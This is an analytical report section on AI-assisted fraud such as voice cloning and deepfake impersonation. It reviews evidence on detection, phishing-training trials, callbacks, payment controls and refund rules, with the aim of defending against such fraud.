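Voice-cloning services could ask for proof that the speaker agrees. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, reviewed six such services. Four had no meaningful technical check, so a customer could clone a voice from a recording after ticking a box to confirm the right to use it. The other two had extra steps to make misuse harder. Consumer Reports recommended that services require a fresh recording of the speaker reading a set consent statement, which a fraudster with a clip from social media wouldn't have. The review is nearly two years old,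 and the services may have changed their rules since. Stricter checks at every commercial service would still not cover models that people can download and run themselves.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output so that software can recognise the output later. Watermarks handle the base-rate problem better than general detectors, because a watermark's designers can make the signal very unlikely to occur by chance. Google's watermark helped expose the forged driving licence that one of the North Korean applicants sent to the fake start-up.

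Detection is harder on phone calls because compression and noise can damage the signal. On 4 December 2026, a South Korean standards body adopted a common way to measure whether software can still find watermarks in noisy or low-quality speech, according to 박 (2026), *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다*. Carriers will be able to compare products under the same conditions. A missing watermark still won't show that a voice is real, because fraudsters can use generators that don't add one.

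### Fake profiles, scam adverts and the law

Platforms that host fake recruiters' accounts and adverts publish large removal figures. LinkedIn said it blocked 80.6 million fake accounts at registration in the second half of 2024, up from 70.1 million in the first half. It also says it catches more than 99% of the fake accounts it removes before any member reports them, but that percentage leaves out the fakes it never found. Software probably registered most of the blocked accounts in bulk, and the total leaves out fraudsters who take over real recruiters' profiles, because they don't register new accounts. The total also doesn't show how long a fake job advert stays online.

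WhatsApp banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. Bans help by interrupting conversations with victims, but a scammer can continue with a new phone number.

In 2024 Google suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts over scams that impersonated public figures, often with AI, and it said that user reports of such adverts then fell by 90%. People only report scams they recognise, so better fakes could also lower the number, but such a large and quick fall is still decent evidence that the suspensions worked.

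Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices. In internal documents that Reuters reported on, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. One document estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day.

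Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts. It said it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. A company can remove that many adverts and still show many more, so the removal figure doesn't contradict the reporting. The fall in user reports is stronger evidence in Meta's favour, though Meta measured it itself.

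The 95% rule involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed frauds that a bank faces. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from losing their accounts by mistake, but an advertiser whom the software rated 90% likely to be a fraudster could keep paying for adverts. For a bank, both errors can be expensive. A platform loses revenue when it bans an advertiser, while the victims bear most of the cost of a scam it misses.

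Governments have begun to change those incentives. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of fraud by their users. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, lets the government require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that can make a platform reimburse the bank that refunded a victim if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. Because this liability covers only content the platform knows about, it gives platforms more reason to act quickly on reports than to look for unreported scams.

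## Spotting fakes: perception tests and training trials

When a fake gets past the filters, the person who receives it has to judge whether it is real. The long-standing advice is to look for bad spelling and listen for a robotic voice. Perception tests measure how well people can spot fakes, and trials with real employees measure whether training helps.

### The same person, or a person at all?

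Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) recorded 220 Americans for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* and used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone each voice from two of that person's recordings.

In the first experiment, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether both came from the same speaker. The researchers didn't mention AI. The typical listener answered "same" for every pair of real recordings of one speaker, for 83% of the pairs in which one clip was a clone, and for 11% of the pairs recorded by two real people with similar voices. So listeners could tell similar voices apart, but they usually mistook a clone for the real speaker.

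In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than guessing on the clones.

The first experiment is closer to what happens in a fraud. Fideuram's chairman had to decide whether the voice was the lawyer's and, as far as we know, wasn't wondering whether it was synthetic. A clone is much more likely to fool listeners who are judging whose voice it is than listeners who are judging whether it is synthetic.

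The clips lasted about five seconds on average. In the second experiment, listeners judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. But in the first experiment, longer clips made listeners more likely to answer "same person", so a long chat may also strengthen a false belief about who is calling. The advice also may not apply to live voice conversion, because the researchers made all their clones from text. In live conversion, a human fraudster answers the questions, and the hesitations are real.

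### Newer fakes and more doubt

In earlier research, people told real from fake only slightly better than chance. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, who judged 55.5% of items correctly across all media and 62% of audio items. The fakes in those studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the averages are a poor guide to current systems.

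Müller and Choong repeated an online listening game from 2021 with voices from 138 speech generators. Each player heard one clip at a time, chose "real" or "fake", and then saw the right answer.

| | 2021 game | 2026 game |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 472 | 1,768 |
| Fakes recognised as fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real voices recognised as real | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust genuine speech but haven't become worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. The second claim is harder to accept. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real voices. They rejected more real voices but caught no more fakes, so they also became worse at telling the two apart.

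The change in the real clips could explain part of the drop. Two of the three collections that supplied them in 2026 came out after the first game, and some of the newer recordings may sound stranger. The players were also volunteers in a game where half the clips were fake, so they probably doubted more voices than they would in everyday life.

The average for fakes combines very different rates for different generators. Players recognised about 75% of the fakes from older types of system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, almost the same as in Barrington's test. Fraudsters can easily buy access to commercial services, so the lower figure is more relevant.

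In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used scam scripts instead of neutral sentences. Two AI voices and two American men read the same openings of fake bank, tax, lottery and prize calls, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, worse than guessing. Most listeners judged six of the eight AI clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI.

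Listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "um"s into the scripts for both the people and the software. Someone reading a scripted "um" may well sound less natural than usual, which could explain some of the mistakes about human voices. With 22 listeners and 16 clips, the exact score is unreliable, but it is useful to know that these cues can mislead, because scripted scam calls could contain them too.

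*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that people without software are unreliable judges of synthetic speech. Fakes may be easier to spot in video. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested 80 people in person on videos with a fake picture, fake sound or both. Hard-of-hearing and hearing participants both scored about 90% on clips where only the sound was faked. The real face may have helped, because viewers could compare the lips with the words.

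Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did no better than guessing at identifying AI-made portraits. For video, accuracy ranged from slightly above guessing to more than 80% for political speeches. Those tests used recorded clips, so they don't show how well a recruiter would spot a live face swap.

### Phone lines, familiar voices and pressure

None of these voice tests reproduced a call from a relative in trouble. Barrington's listeners heard clean, high-quality recordings, whereas a phone line hides some traces of synthesis and adds noise that people may mistake for a sign of authenticity or fakery. Barrington's participants often mentioned background noise as a clue, but it had no measurable effect on their accuracy. People would probably do worse on a real phone line, where they could also blame anything odd on a poor connection.

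Knowing the speaker could make a fake easier or harder to spot. In the study of political speeches that Barrington and colleagues cite, viewers knew the speakers well and did much better than participants in most tests, but they also had pictures and a typical speaking style to help them. Staff at Wiz rejected a clone because they knew how their chief executive spoke at work. But Sharon Brightwell knew her own daughter's voice and still believed the caller. Someone who expects to hear a particular person may need only a rough likeness to be convinced, especially if the voice is crying. A test in which relatives cloned one another's voices, with consent, would be much more informative than another test with strangers.

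Pressure also matters, and laboratory participants feel little of it. They can give the voice their full attention because judging it is their only task, while a parent who gets a scam call is frightened and thinking about bail. Even suspicion may not protect people. Bhatti and colleagues cite a study of telephone scams in which people often expressed doubts but still went along with the caller.

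Practice improves detection a little. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, and it stopped improving after about 20. Some of the gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 were still playing at round 50. Müller and Choong also cite an earlier study in English and Mandarin in which training brought minimal benefit. Players found out at once whether they were right, but people rarely find out whether an ordinary call was genuine, so they learn much less from everyday experience.

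### Three trials of workplace training

There is much better evidence on workplace training than on listening practice because large employers have tested training on their own staff. In embedded training, the common form, the employer sends simulated phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Three studies compared trained staff with a randomly chosen group that had no training during the trial: *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) and *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025).

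| Employer | Staff in the trial | Untrained group | Test emails per person | Difference in click rate with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large logistics, finance and transport company, 2019–20 | 14,733 | about 7,400 | 8 | 0.9 points higher |
| US hospital system, 2023 | 19,789 | about 3,950 | up to 8 | 1.7 points lower |
| US financial technology firm, 2024–25 | 12,511 | 462 | 1 | 0.7 points higher |

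At the logistics company, staff in the training group clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails), compared with 3,087 times (5.2%) in the other half. They also more often did things that Lain and colleagues call dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling the hidden program in an attachment. The training was an optional web page. In a survey afterwards, 43% of the people who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe. That might explain why training backfired, although only 151 people completed the survey.

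The hospital trial was the most careful. Ho's team compared an untrained group, who saw an error page after clicking, with groups that received one of four lessons. Each lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email that had fooled the person. Trained staff had about 9.5% lower odds of clicking, an absolute difference of 1.7 percentage points. Changing the subject line made a much larger difference. An email about an insurance enrolment period fooled 7.6% of recipients, while one about a new vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

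Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than people who had received one but not finished it. Completing static lessons brought no such benefit. Ho's team takes this contrast as evidence that the interactive exercise taught something, because if careful people were simply more likely to finish lessons, the same pattern would appear with static ones. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since finishing a quiz takes more motivation than scrolling to the end of a page. To test it, researchers would need to require a randomly chosen group to finish the exercise.

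Embedded training also misses most of the people it is meant for, because only those who click see a lesson. In a typical month, about nine in ten hospital staff didn't click, yet 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eight months.

At the financial firm, trained staff took a mandatory course before the test. Some watched videos and took a quiz, and others also practised on sample emails. In the test, 10.5% of trained staff and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked. The untrained group was too small to support Rozema and Davis's conclusion that training doesn't work. About 45 of its 462 people clicked, so the result is compatible with training having cut the click rate by about two points or raised it by more than three. The trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the hospital's.

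One pattern in Rozema and Davis's data favours training. Relative to how each group did on the easy emails, trained staff did nine to ten points better than untrained staff on the hardest ones. The paper treats the overall pattern as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 would pass the usual 0.05 threshold. Only about 170 untrained people can have received a hard email, so another trial should test the pattern before anyone relies on it. If the pattern is real, it would be important because the hard emails had few visible mistakes and fitted the recipient's work, as emails written by a good language model do.

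A smaller follow-up by Lain and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that embedded training helped slightly, according to Ho and colleagues. But staff who only received emails warning of consequences for failing future tests did just as well. The main benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists, which costs much less than a course.

The newest study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), uses older data, covering 19,341 employees and 17 simulated campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson immediately, so these rates can't separate the lesson's effect from the differences between people who click and people who don't. They do show that the people who most need help still click far more often than average after one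 lesson.

These trials are indirect evidence about executive impersonation and family-emergency calls. Lain's partner company cancelled a simulated email from a fake chief executive because it had caused confusion among staff. Rozema and Davis left out family emergencies to avoid distressing people.

### How a click rate can fall without any learning

Companies that sell training report better results. Lain and colleagues cite an industry report that attributes customers' improvement to training but includes no controlled test. The usual evidence is a click rate that falls over several months. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) similarly compares results over a year of continuous training with a January baseline. Without an untrained group for comparison, such a fall could have at least three causes besides learning.

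A company's click rate can fall because its test emails became easier. In the hospital trial, 30.8% of recipients clicked on the vacation email and only 1.85% on an email about a problem with their login. An employer that sent the first in January and the second in December could report a 94% drop in clicks even if nobody had learned anything. Rozema and Davis found a smaller difference, with click rates of 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. They warn that a company with a target of about 2% may reach it by sending emails that look nothing like a serious attack.

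Click rates can also fall because of events outside the training, such as news of a fraud at a competitor, a better mail filter or a warning from a colleague. Including an untrained group would make this visible, because its click rate would fall too.

Third, staff turnover can lower a company's click rate even if nobody gets better at spotting fakes. If a company has 800 long-serving employees who click on 5% of test emails and 200 temporary workers who click on 30%, its overall rate is 10%. If the temporary workers leave and nobody replaces them, the rate drops to 5%. Lain and colleagues found that employees aged 18 and 19 were much more likely to click than other age groups, so a change in the age of the staff can also change the rate. Old accounts cause a similar error. Ho's team removed the accounts of people who weren't active employees, because nobody opens those emails and they make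 the staff look more careful than they are.

Proofpoint, which supplied the embedded lessons in the hospital trial, accepted in a blog post that the trial's results were unsurprising and argued that research on learning could have predicted them. As a training company, it has an obvious interest in blaming the format of the lessons rather than the idea of training, but the short viewing times in Ho's data support its explanation. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney (2026) discuss with experts why many programmes fail and what companies could measure instead of clicks.

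### Public lessons and practice games

Employers can require staff to take a course, but a bank or police force can't require the public to read its advice, and the people who do read it are probably those who already worry about fraud. The workplace results therefore seem more likely to overstate than understate what a leaflet or short video can do.

The gains from training also fade. Ho and colleagues review earlier studies in which volunteers scored higher on security quizzes straight after training but fell back to their old level within four or five months. In another study, the gain was gone after one month. Ho's team looked for the same decline in hospital staff, who took a mandatory security course once a year. Staff who had just taken it clicked as often as those who had taken it almost a year earlier. A permanent benefit could also explain this, but since quiz scores fall so quickly,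 it seems more likely that the course had little effect on clicking from the start.

Practice games, such as Müller and Choong's listening game, make learning more active. Players of that game improved modestly while receiving instant corrections, and most left early. Evaluations of such games should also report how often players reject genuine messages, because a game that teaches people to answer "fake" more often will raise their scores on fakes even if they are no better at telling the difference. Müller and Choong recommend that awareness campaigns warn against too much suspicion as well as too little, because a person who doubts every voice may ignore a real call from a bank or a hospital.

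Reports from staff give a rough measure of the burden of false alarms. At the logistics company, employees used a new button to report 7,191 emails that weren't part of the experiment, and 3,531 of them were harmless. These mistakes created little work, because software sorted the reports and the company's technical staff had to examine only about 1.5 a day. A false alarm does much more harm when a customer refuses to speak to the real bank.

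Lain's follow-up study found that training could also cause misunderstandings and overconfidence among employees. Many people are confident to begin with. About 93% of the working adults surveyed by Francia and colleagues said they were very or somewhat confident that they could detect phishing, though many then said they would open links in emails they knew were simulated attacks.

### Warnings at the moment of risk

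A warning that appears with the suspicious message doesn't depend on memory. Lain's trial also tested such warnings, randomly assigning staff to see none, a short one or a detailed one at the top of the test emails. Staff clicked on about 10.1% of the emails without a warning (3,964 clicks), 3.6% with a short one (1,427) and 3.3% with a detailed one (1,289). The short warning cut clicks by about 64%, while the hospital's lessons cut the odds of clicking by less than a tenth. Explaining why an email looked suspicious added no significant benefit.

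The result probably overstates how well warnings work in real use. The company put them only on the simulated phishing emails, so staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. In daily use, some warnings would appear on genuine messages, and people would start to ignore them. A polite impersonation of an executive may also fail to trigger a warning. Phone makers and banks face the same difficulty with warnings during calls and payments.

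In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI uses complaint data to find people who are being drawn into cryptocurrency investment fraud, then contacts them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them didn't know they were being cheated. Agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and another victim from selling a house to invest $500,000. They also referred 38 people to specialists for suicide intervention.

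The 78% unaware rate doesn't apply to all fraud victims, because the FBI was looking for people it could still help, and someone who has recognised the fraud has usually stopped paying. But it does show the limits of general advice. These people had presumably seen warnings about investment scams and still didn't apply them to the friend or adviser they had been messaging for weeks. The FBI's call told them about their own case, which a public campaign couldn't do.

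The FBI estimates that the notified victims saved about $226 million in 2025, or about $60,000 each. This figure depends on assumptions about how much more they would have sent, and there is no comparison group of similar victims whom agents didn't call. A randomised test would be hard to defend because it would leave some victims to lose their savings. The FBI could instead compare people it reached early with people it reached later because of a backlog. Even if the true figure is half the estimate, the savings are large for a programme that contacted fewer than 4,000 people, but they are a small part of the $7.2 billion that victims of this fraud reported losing that year.

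The approach would be harder to use against the frauds in this report's main cases. Investment scams last weeks or months, which gives investigators time to find the victim, but a fake finance director may have the money within an hour. Fraudsters can also pose as the FBI and offer to recover lost money, so a victim needs a safe way to check whether a call from the FBI is real.

### What education can still teach

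Teaching people to look for spelling mistakes and strange voices is much less useful than it was, because language models correct the spelling and perception tests show that people judge voices badly. Rozema and Davis raise the same doubt about the scale they used to rate their emails, which assumes that visible errors make an email easier to spot as fake. Training can still teach people to notice what the sender wants, and to check any request for money, a password or secrecy even if the message has no mistakes and the voice sounds right.

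People seem willing to check, since many of Francia's participants who wouldn't have opened the link said they would investigate the email. But an employee who investigates by replying to it, or by calling the number in it, will reach the fraudster. Useful training would therefore have people practise callbacks until they become routine. The three workplace trials counted clicks and reports, so they don't show whether teaching this habit works. A company that tests its accounts department with false payment requests could also record whether trained staff call back more often than untrained staff.

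The evidence for quick reporting is better. In Lain's trial, about 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers calculate that if 100 people in a company of 1,000 received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, probably one of them within five minutes. At the financial firm, the median report came after 21 minutes. For 9 of the 17 test emails that people both clicked and reported, the first report came before the first click. One employee's report can protect colleagues who would have been fooled, if the security team acts on it.

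Tailored emails weaken this defence. If a fraudster sends every employee a different message, a report of one may not help the security team find the others unless the emails share a link or sender. If the fraudster phones a single clerk, nobody else can raise the alarm. The victim then has to make the report, and few do. Among the staff in Lain's trial who had entered a password or taken another dangerous action without being shown a lesson, only 6% reported the email straight away. Some didn't realise what had happened, but fear of blame probably kept others quiet. Staff who were told they had caught a malicious email went on to report more, which suggests that replying to reports is worth the effort.

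Reporting a fraud after the payment can still save the money. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million, or 58%. That rate covers only the cases the team took on, so it is much higher than the recovery rate for fraud in general. In March 2025 the team received a complaint about a Missouri home buyer who had sent more than $1.3 million to a false account, and it had the account frozen. A month later, fraudsters tricked a city government in Oregon into sending more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier report, the account's bank contacted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

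## Verification rules and payment controls

The Oregon city's bank recalled the $6 million without deciding whether an email looked genuine. Verification rules and payment controls similarly have staff check something that a better fake can't change, rather than judge a message or a voice. For example, staff can ask whether the finance director, reached through the company's own directory, knows about the payment. These rules work equally well against a cloned voice, a good mimic and a silicone mask.

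Verification rules and payment controls can still fail if staff skip them, if the fraudster controls the channel staff use for the check, or if the person who confirms the request has fallen for the same story.

Suppose a gang targets a British company late on a Friday. A payments clerk gets an email in the finance director's name about a secret takeover, then a call in the director's voice. Someone posing as a lawyer then sends bank details, and the clerk has until five o'clock to send £240,000 to a business the company has never paid.

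### Callbacks

If the clerk hangs up and calls the finance director on the number already on file, the director will know nothing about a takeover and the attempt will end. The number must come from a record the gang couldn't have supplied or altered. To check the "lawyer", the clerk could call the law firm's switchboard on a number from an old invoice, because the gang would answer the number given in the lawyer's email.

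Fraudsters can try to get the phone number on file changed before they request a payment. Someone posing as a supplier announces a new number, then sends new bank details a few weeks later. A change of contact details therefore needs its own callback to the old number. Criminals can also take over a phone number by persuading the phone company to move it to their SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints of this in 2025, compared with 24,768 of business email compromise, so it is probably a rare way around a callback.

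A callback can also fail if it goes to the wrong person. At Fideuram, the head of finance could have called the chairman on the right number and got an honest confirmation, because the chairman believed the story too. The call has to go to the person who supposedly started the request, in that case the group's chief executive.

The most dangerous gap in a callback rule is an exception for senior staff. If the finance director can tell a clerk to skip the callback, so can anyone who can imitate the director's voice. The exception also fails when the real director has been deceived and orders the payment in good faith. A company can close this gap by having its payment system hold the money until a second person records the call, with no override for anyone, even if the payment is delayed because the director can't be reached.

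### Two approvers, limits and delays

Double approval requires one person to enter a payment and another to release it. In the Friday attempt, the gang would have to deceive both people before five o'clock, and the second might know that the director is on holiday.

Requiring a second approver helps more if that person makes a separate check. Suppose each approver would fall for a particular fraud one time in five. The fraud would succeed one time in 25 if they check separately, but one time in five if the second simply trusts the first. A company gets most of the benefit by making the second approver responsible for the callback.

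Payment limits reduce the damage when the other checks fail. For example, a company could allow no more than £25,000 in total to new payees within 48 hours. The limit has to cover all new payees together, or fraudsters will split the money among several accounts. They can still get around it by sending a small invoice weeks earlier, so that the account no longer counts as new.

A delay gives people time to check a transfer, but it doesn't detect fraud. At Fideuram, a bank that had received some of the money raised the alarm, so holding every transfer for two days would have delayed the alarm too. A delay helps only if somebody makes a callback before it ends.

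Delays also inconvenience honest customers. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, published by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, argues for slowing payments to give people time to think, but warns that slowing or stopping legitimate ones has economic and social costs. Holding only large first payments to new payees is a reasonable compromise for a company, since few of them are urgent.

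### Sign-in methods that fail on a fake site

Fraudsters who have broken into a finance director's mailbox can read about real deals and reply "yes, go ahead" when a worried clerk emails to check. Phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a passkey or a physical security key, makes the break-in much harder.

When someone registers a passkey, their device creates a pair of linked digital keys. The website stores one, and the device keeps the other secret and ties it to the site's address. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number, which the device signs with its secret key. An imitation site has a different address, so the device has no key for it, and the user has nothing to type in or read out to a caller.

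One-time passcodes lack this protection, because a victim can pass them on. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, criminals now persuade people to reveal these codes and use them to shop online or add a stolen card to a digital wallet. The codes and other checks have made each theft smaller. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss in fraud with stolen card details fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases more than doubled, so total losses fell only from £432 million to £424 million.

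Passkeys have a weak point at the help desk, where a caller posing as an executive with a lost phone can ask staff to register a new device. Resets therefore need a callback as well. Passkeys also do not directly stop authorised payment fraud, because the clerk who sends the £240,000 has signed in properly.

### Code words and private questions

A family has no payment system to enforce a rule, but it can agree on a code word. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received one morning in May. A man said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter wasn't at the grocery store where the caller had promised to release her, Del Mastro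 phoned her and found that she had been at work all day.

Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that families should agree on a word only they know. A fraudster using a cloned voice can't supply it unless the family agreed on it in messages the fraudster has read.

The bigger difficulty is using the code word under pressure. Del Mastro's caller asked whether anyone was with her and told her not to speak. A parent in that state may not think of the code word, and a real child may not remember it after a car crash. If the caller doesn't give the code word, the parent should call the relative directly, or someone who is with them, rather than conclude that the caller is a fraud. If the caller won't allow anyone to hang up, another person in the house can make the call.

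Private questions, like the one that ended the Ferrari call, need no preparation. But they fail if the fraudster can find the answer, such as a pet's name on Instagram or a detail from an email thread in a compromised mailbox.

### How strong is the case for callbacks?

There may be no large trial of callback rules, and the workplace training trials didn't measure callbacks. The case for callbacks therefore rests on their logic, on individual fraud cases, and on payment data that can't separate their effect from everything else companies and banks do.

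The individual frauds support verification rules. Contact with the real person or office exposed the deception at Arup, in the Brightwell call and in Del Mastro's case, but only after at least some of the money had gone. Checking earlier would probably have prevented the loss. It is less clear how often people would check while a convincing caller is telling them not to.

Companies could measure part of this with little effort by checking their phone records for every new payee and counting how often someone called the number on file before the first payment.

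Verification calls cost little. A company that handles 600 new or changed payees a year and spends ten minutes on each call needs 100 hours, or about £3,000 if staff time costs £30 an hour. British business accounts lost an average of about £23,000 per invoice fraud in 2025, so preventing one every seven or eight years would pay for the calls. Banks recorded only 1,217 such cases that year, so many companies would wait longer than that to prevent one. A company can save money by calling only about payments above a threshold. Fraudsters may learn to stay below it, but the threshold then limits the loss from each request.

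### Checking the payee's name

A payee-name check compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch before the money is sent. The largest British banks introduced this in 2020, and more firms joined in 2023 and 2024. The check can catch a forged invoice that combines a real supplier's name with a fraudster's account number.

A name check doesn't help when the fraudster has given the payer the account holder's real name. In the Friday attempt, the "lawyer" supplies both the account number and the name of the company that owns it, so the names match, which may reassure the clerk. Fraudsters can also explain a mismatch in advance, for instance by saying the money has to go through a holding company to keep the takeover secret.

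UK Finance separates frauds in which the money goes to someone other than the intended payee, which a name check might catch, from those in which the intended payee is the fraudster.

| Losses to authorised payment fraud, UK | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive impersonation | £4.8m | £12.7m | £11.6m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Invoices with changed bank details | £68.8m | £56.7m | £50.3m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
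| Posing as the bank or police | £90.9m | £137.3m | £78.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £57.3m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| Investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams | £200.5m | £298.8m | £261.5m | £323.9m | £437.2m |

Impersonation and invoice frauds fell from 52% of losses in 2020 to 24% in 2025, as one would expect if name checks and bank warnings were working. But name checks clearly weren't the only cause, because losses to executive impersonation more than doubled in the year after the largest banks introduced the checks, and stayed at about £12 million until 2024.

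The sudden drop in 2025 came from both fewer cases (197, down from 277) and smaller thefts. Companies' own rules and tighter control of the accounts that receive stolen money may have helped. With so few cases, one theft the size of Arup's would have more than quadrupled the total. Still, British losses to executive impersonation halved while voice cloning improved, which is evidence against the idea that cloned executives are overwhelming companies' defences.

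Banks in the euro area have had to check payees' names since October 2025. In the second half of that year, the fraud rate on instant transfers was 38% lower than in the previous six months and 53% lower than a year before, according to Bank of Italy figures reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Payments* (2026). The Bank of Italy attributes the drop to stronger prevention and awareness campaigns after the new EU rules on instant payments, which include the name check.

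Going by those two percentages, the rate had already fallen by about a quarter before the checks became compulsory, and the checks applied for less than half of the final period. The same EU rules also made instant transfers cheaper and more widely available. If that brought in many ordinary payments, the fraud rate would fall even if the number of frauds stayed the same. Fraud by manipulation grew and now makes up 72% of the money lost to fraudulent bank transfers in Italy. In one common version, a parent gets a text from a "child" with a broken phone and may willingly enter a stranger's name.

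Irish figures for 2025 are even less informative about the checks, which applied only in the last twelve weeks of that year. Payment fraud in Ireland rose by 27% to €179 million in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

### Refunds for British victims

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most consumers who lose money to authorised payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The receiving firm's share was the bigger change, because firms previously lost little when criminals used their accounts to collect stolen money.

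The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and only payments between British accounts. A company that can send £240,000 in one afternoon is almost certainly too big to qualify. In 2025, banks returned 20% of the money lost to executive impersonation, compared with 80% of the money lost to people impersonating bank staff or police. The rule also wouldn't cover the Brightwell or Del Mastro calls if they happened in Britain, because one victim handed over cash and the other sent money abroad.

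Consumers have clearly gained. In the first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the losses that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all losses to this type of fraud over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. Refund rates still range from 21% to 94% across firms, though part of that gap comes from how they record claims.

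Frontier Economics also found that monthly losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in the last nine months of 2023, after seasonal adjustment, a reduction of £73 million a year. Banks, however, reported a 19% rise in authorised payment fraud in 2025. The results differ mainly because Frontier counted frauds on the day the money left, and only if victims reported them within six months, while banks count claims on the day they close them.

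UK Finance (2026) fairly objected that Frontier's method misses investment and romance scams, whose victims may take months or years to realise what has happened. Frontier accepts that it can't yet judge investment scams. But the method suits impersonation frauds, in which someone poses as a relative, a bank or an employer, because victims usually discover them within days, so the fall in these frauds is probably real.

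It is harder to establish whether the refund rule caused the decline, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier's best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this would have happened without the rule, because firms tend to improve after an unusually bad period, and weaker firms may have been catching up anyway. But reductions of more than half at all five of the worst-hit firms seem too large for chance alone, and managers said they spent more on prevention because they now had to pay refunds. One firm, whose chief executive led a review of its controls, said the rule was the main reason for its investment and reported losses about half what it had forecast.

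There is little sign so far that guaranteed refunds have made people careless or tempted them to invent frauds, as critics feared. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, and 0.2% because the claim was false. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so carelessness could still grow as more people hear about it.

### Fraud that moved elsewhere, and payments that got stuck

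Some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of that rise, the increase would cancel more than half of the £73 million reduction. Firms also spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention and administration. Frontier puts the net effect between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, counting all the international rise as a cost and adding an allowance for late-reported frauds. The estimate leaves out the distress people avoid and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

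Losses on transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. They were already growing in 2023, so the rule can't be the only cause.

There is little evidence on blocked legitimate payments. Firms said they apply extra checks mainly to cryptocurrency and international payments, and to customers they consider vulnerable or suspicious. One payment provider said additional approval screens may lead some customers to abandon purchases, but its completion rates were broadly stable and use of Faster Payments continued to grow. Regularly publishing the number of genuine payments that banks delayed or refused, alongside the fraud figures, would make the trade-off between preventing fraud and disrupting genuine payments much clearer.

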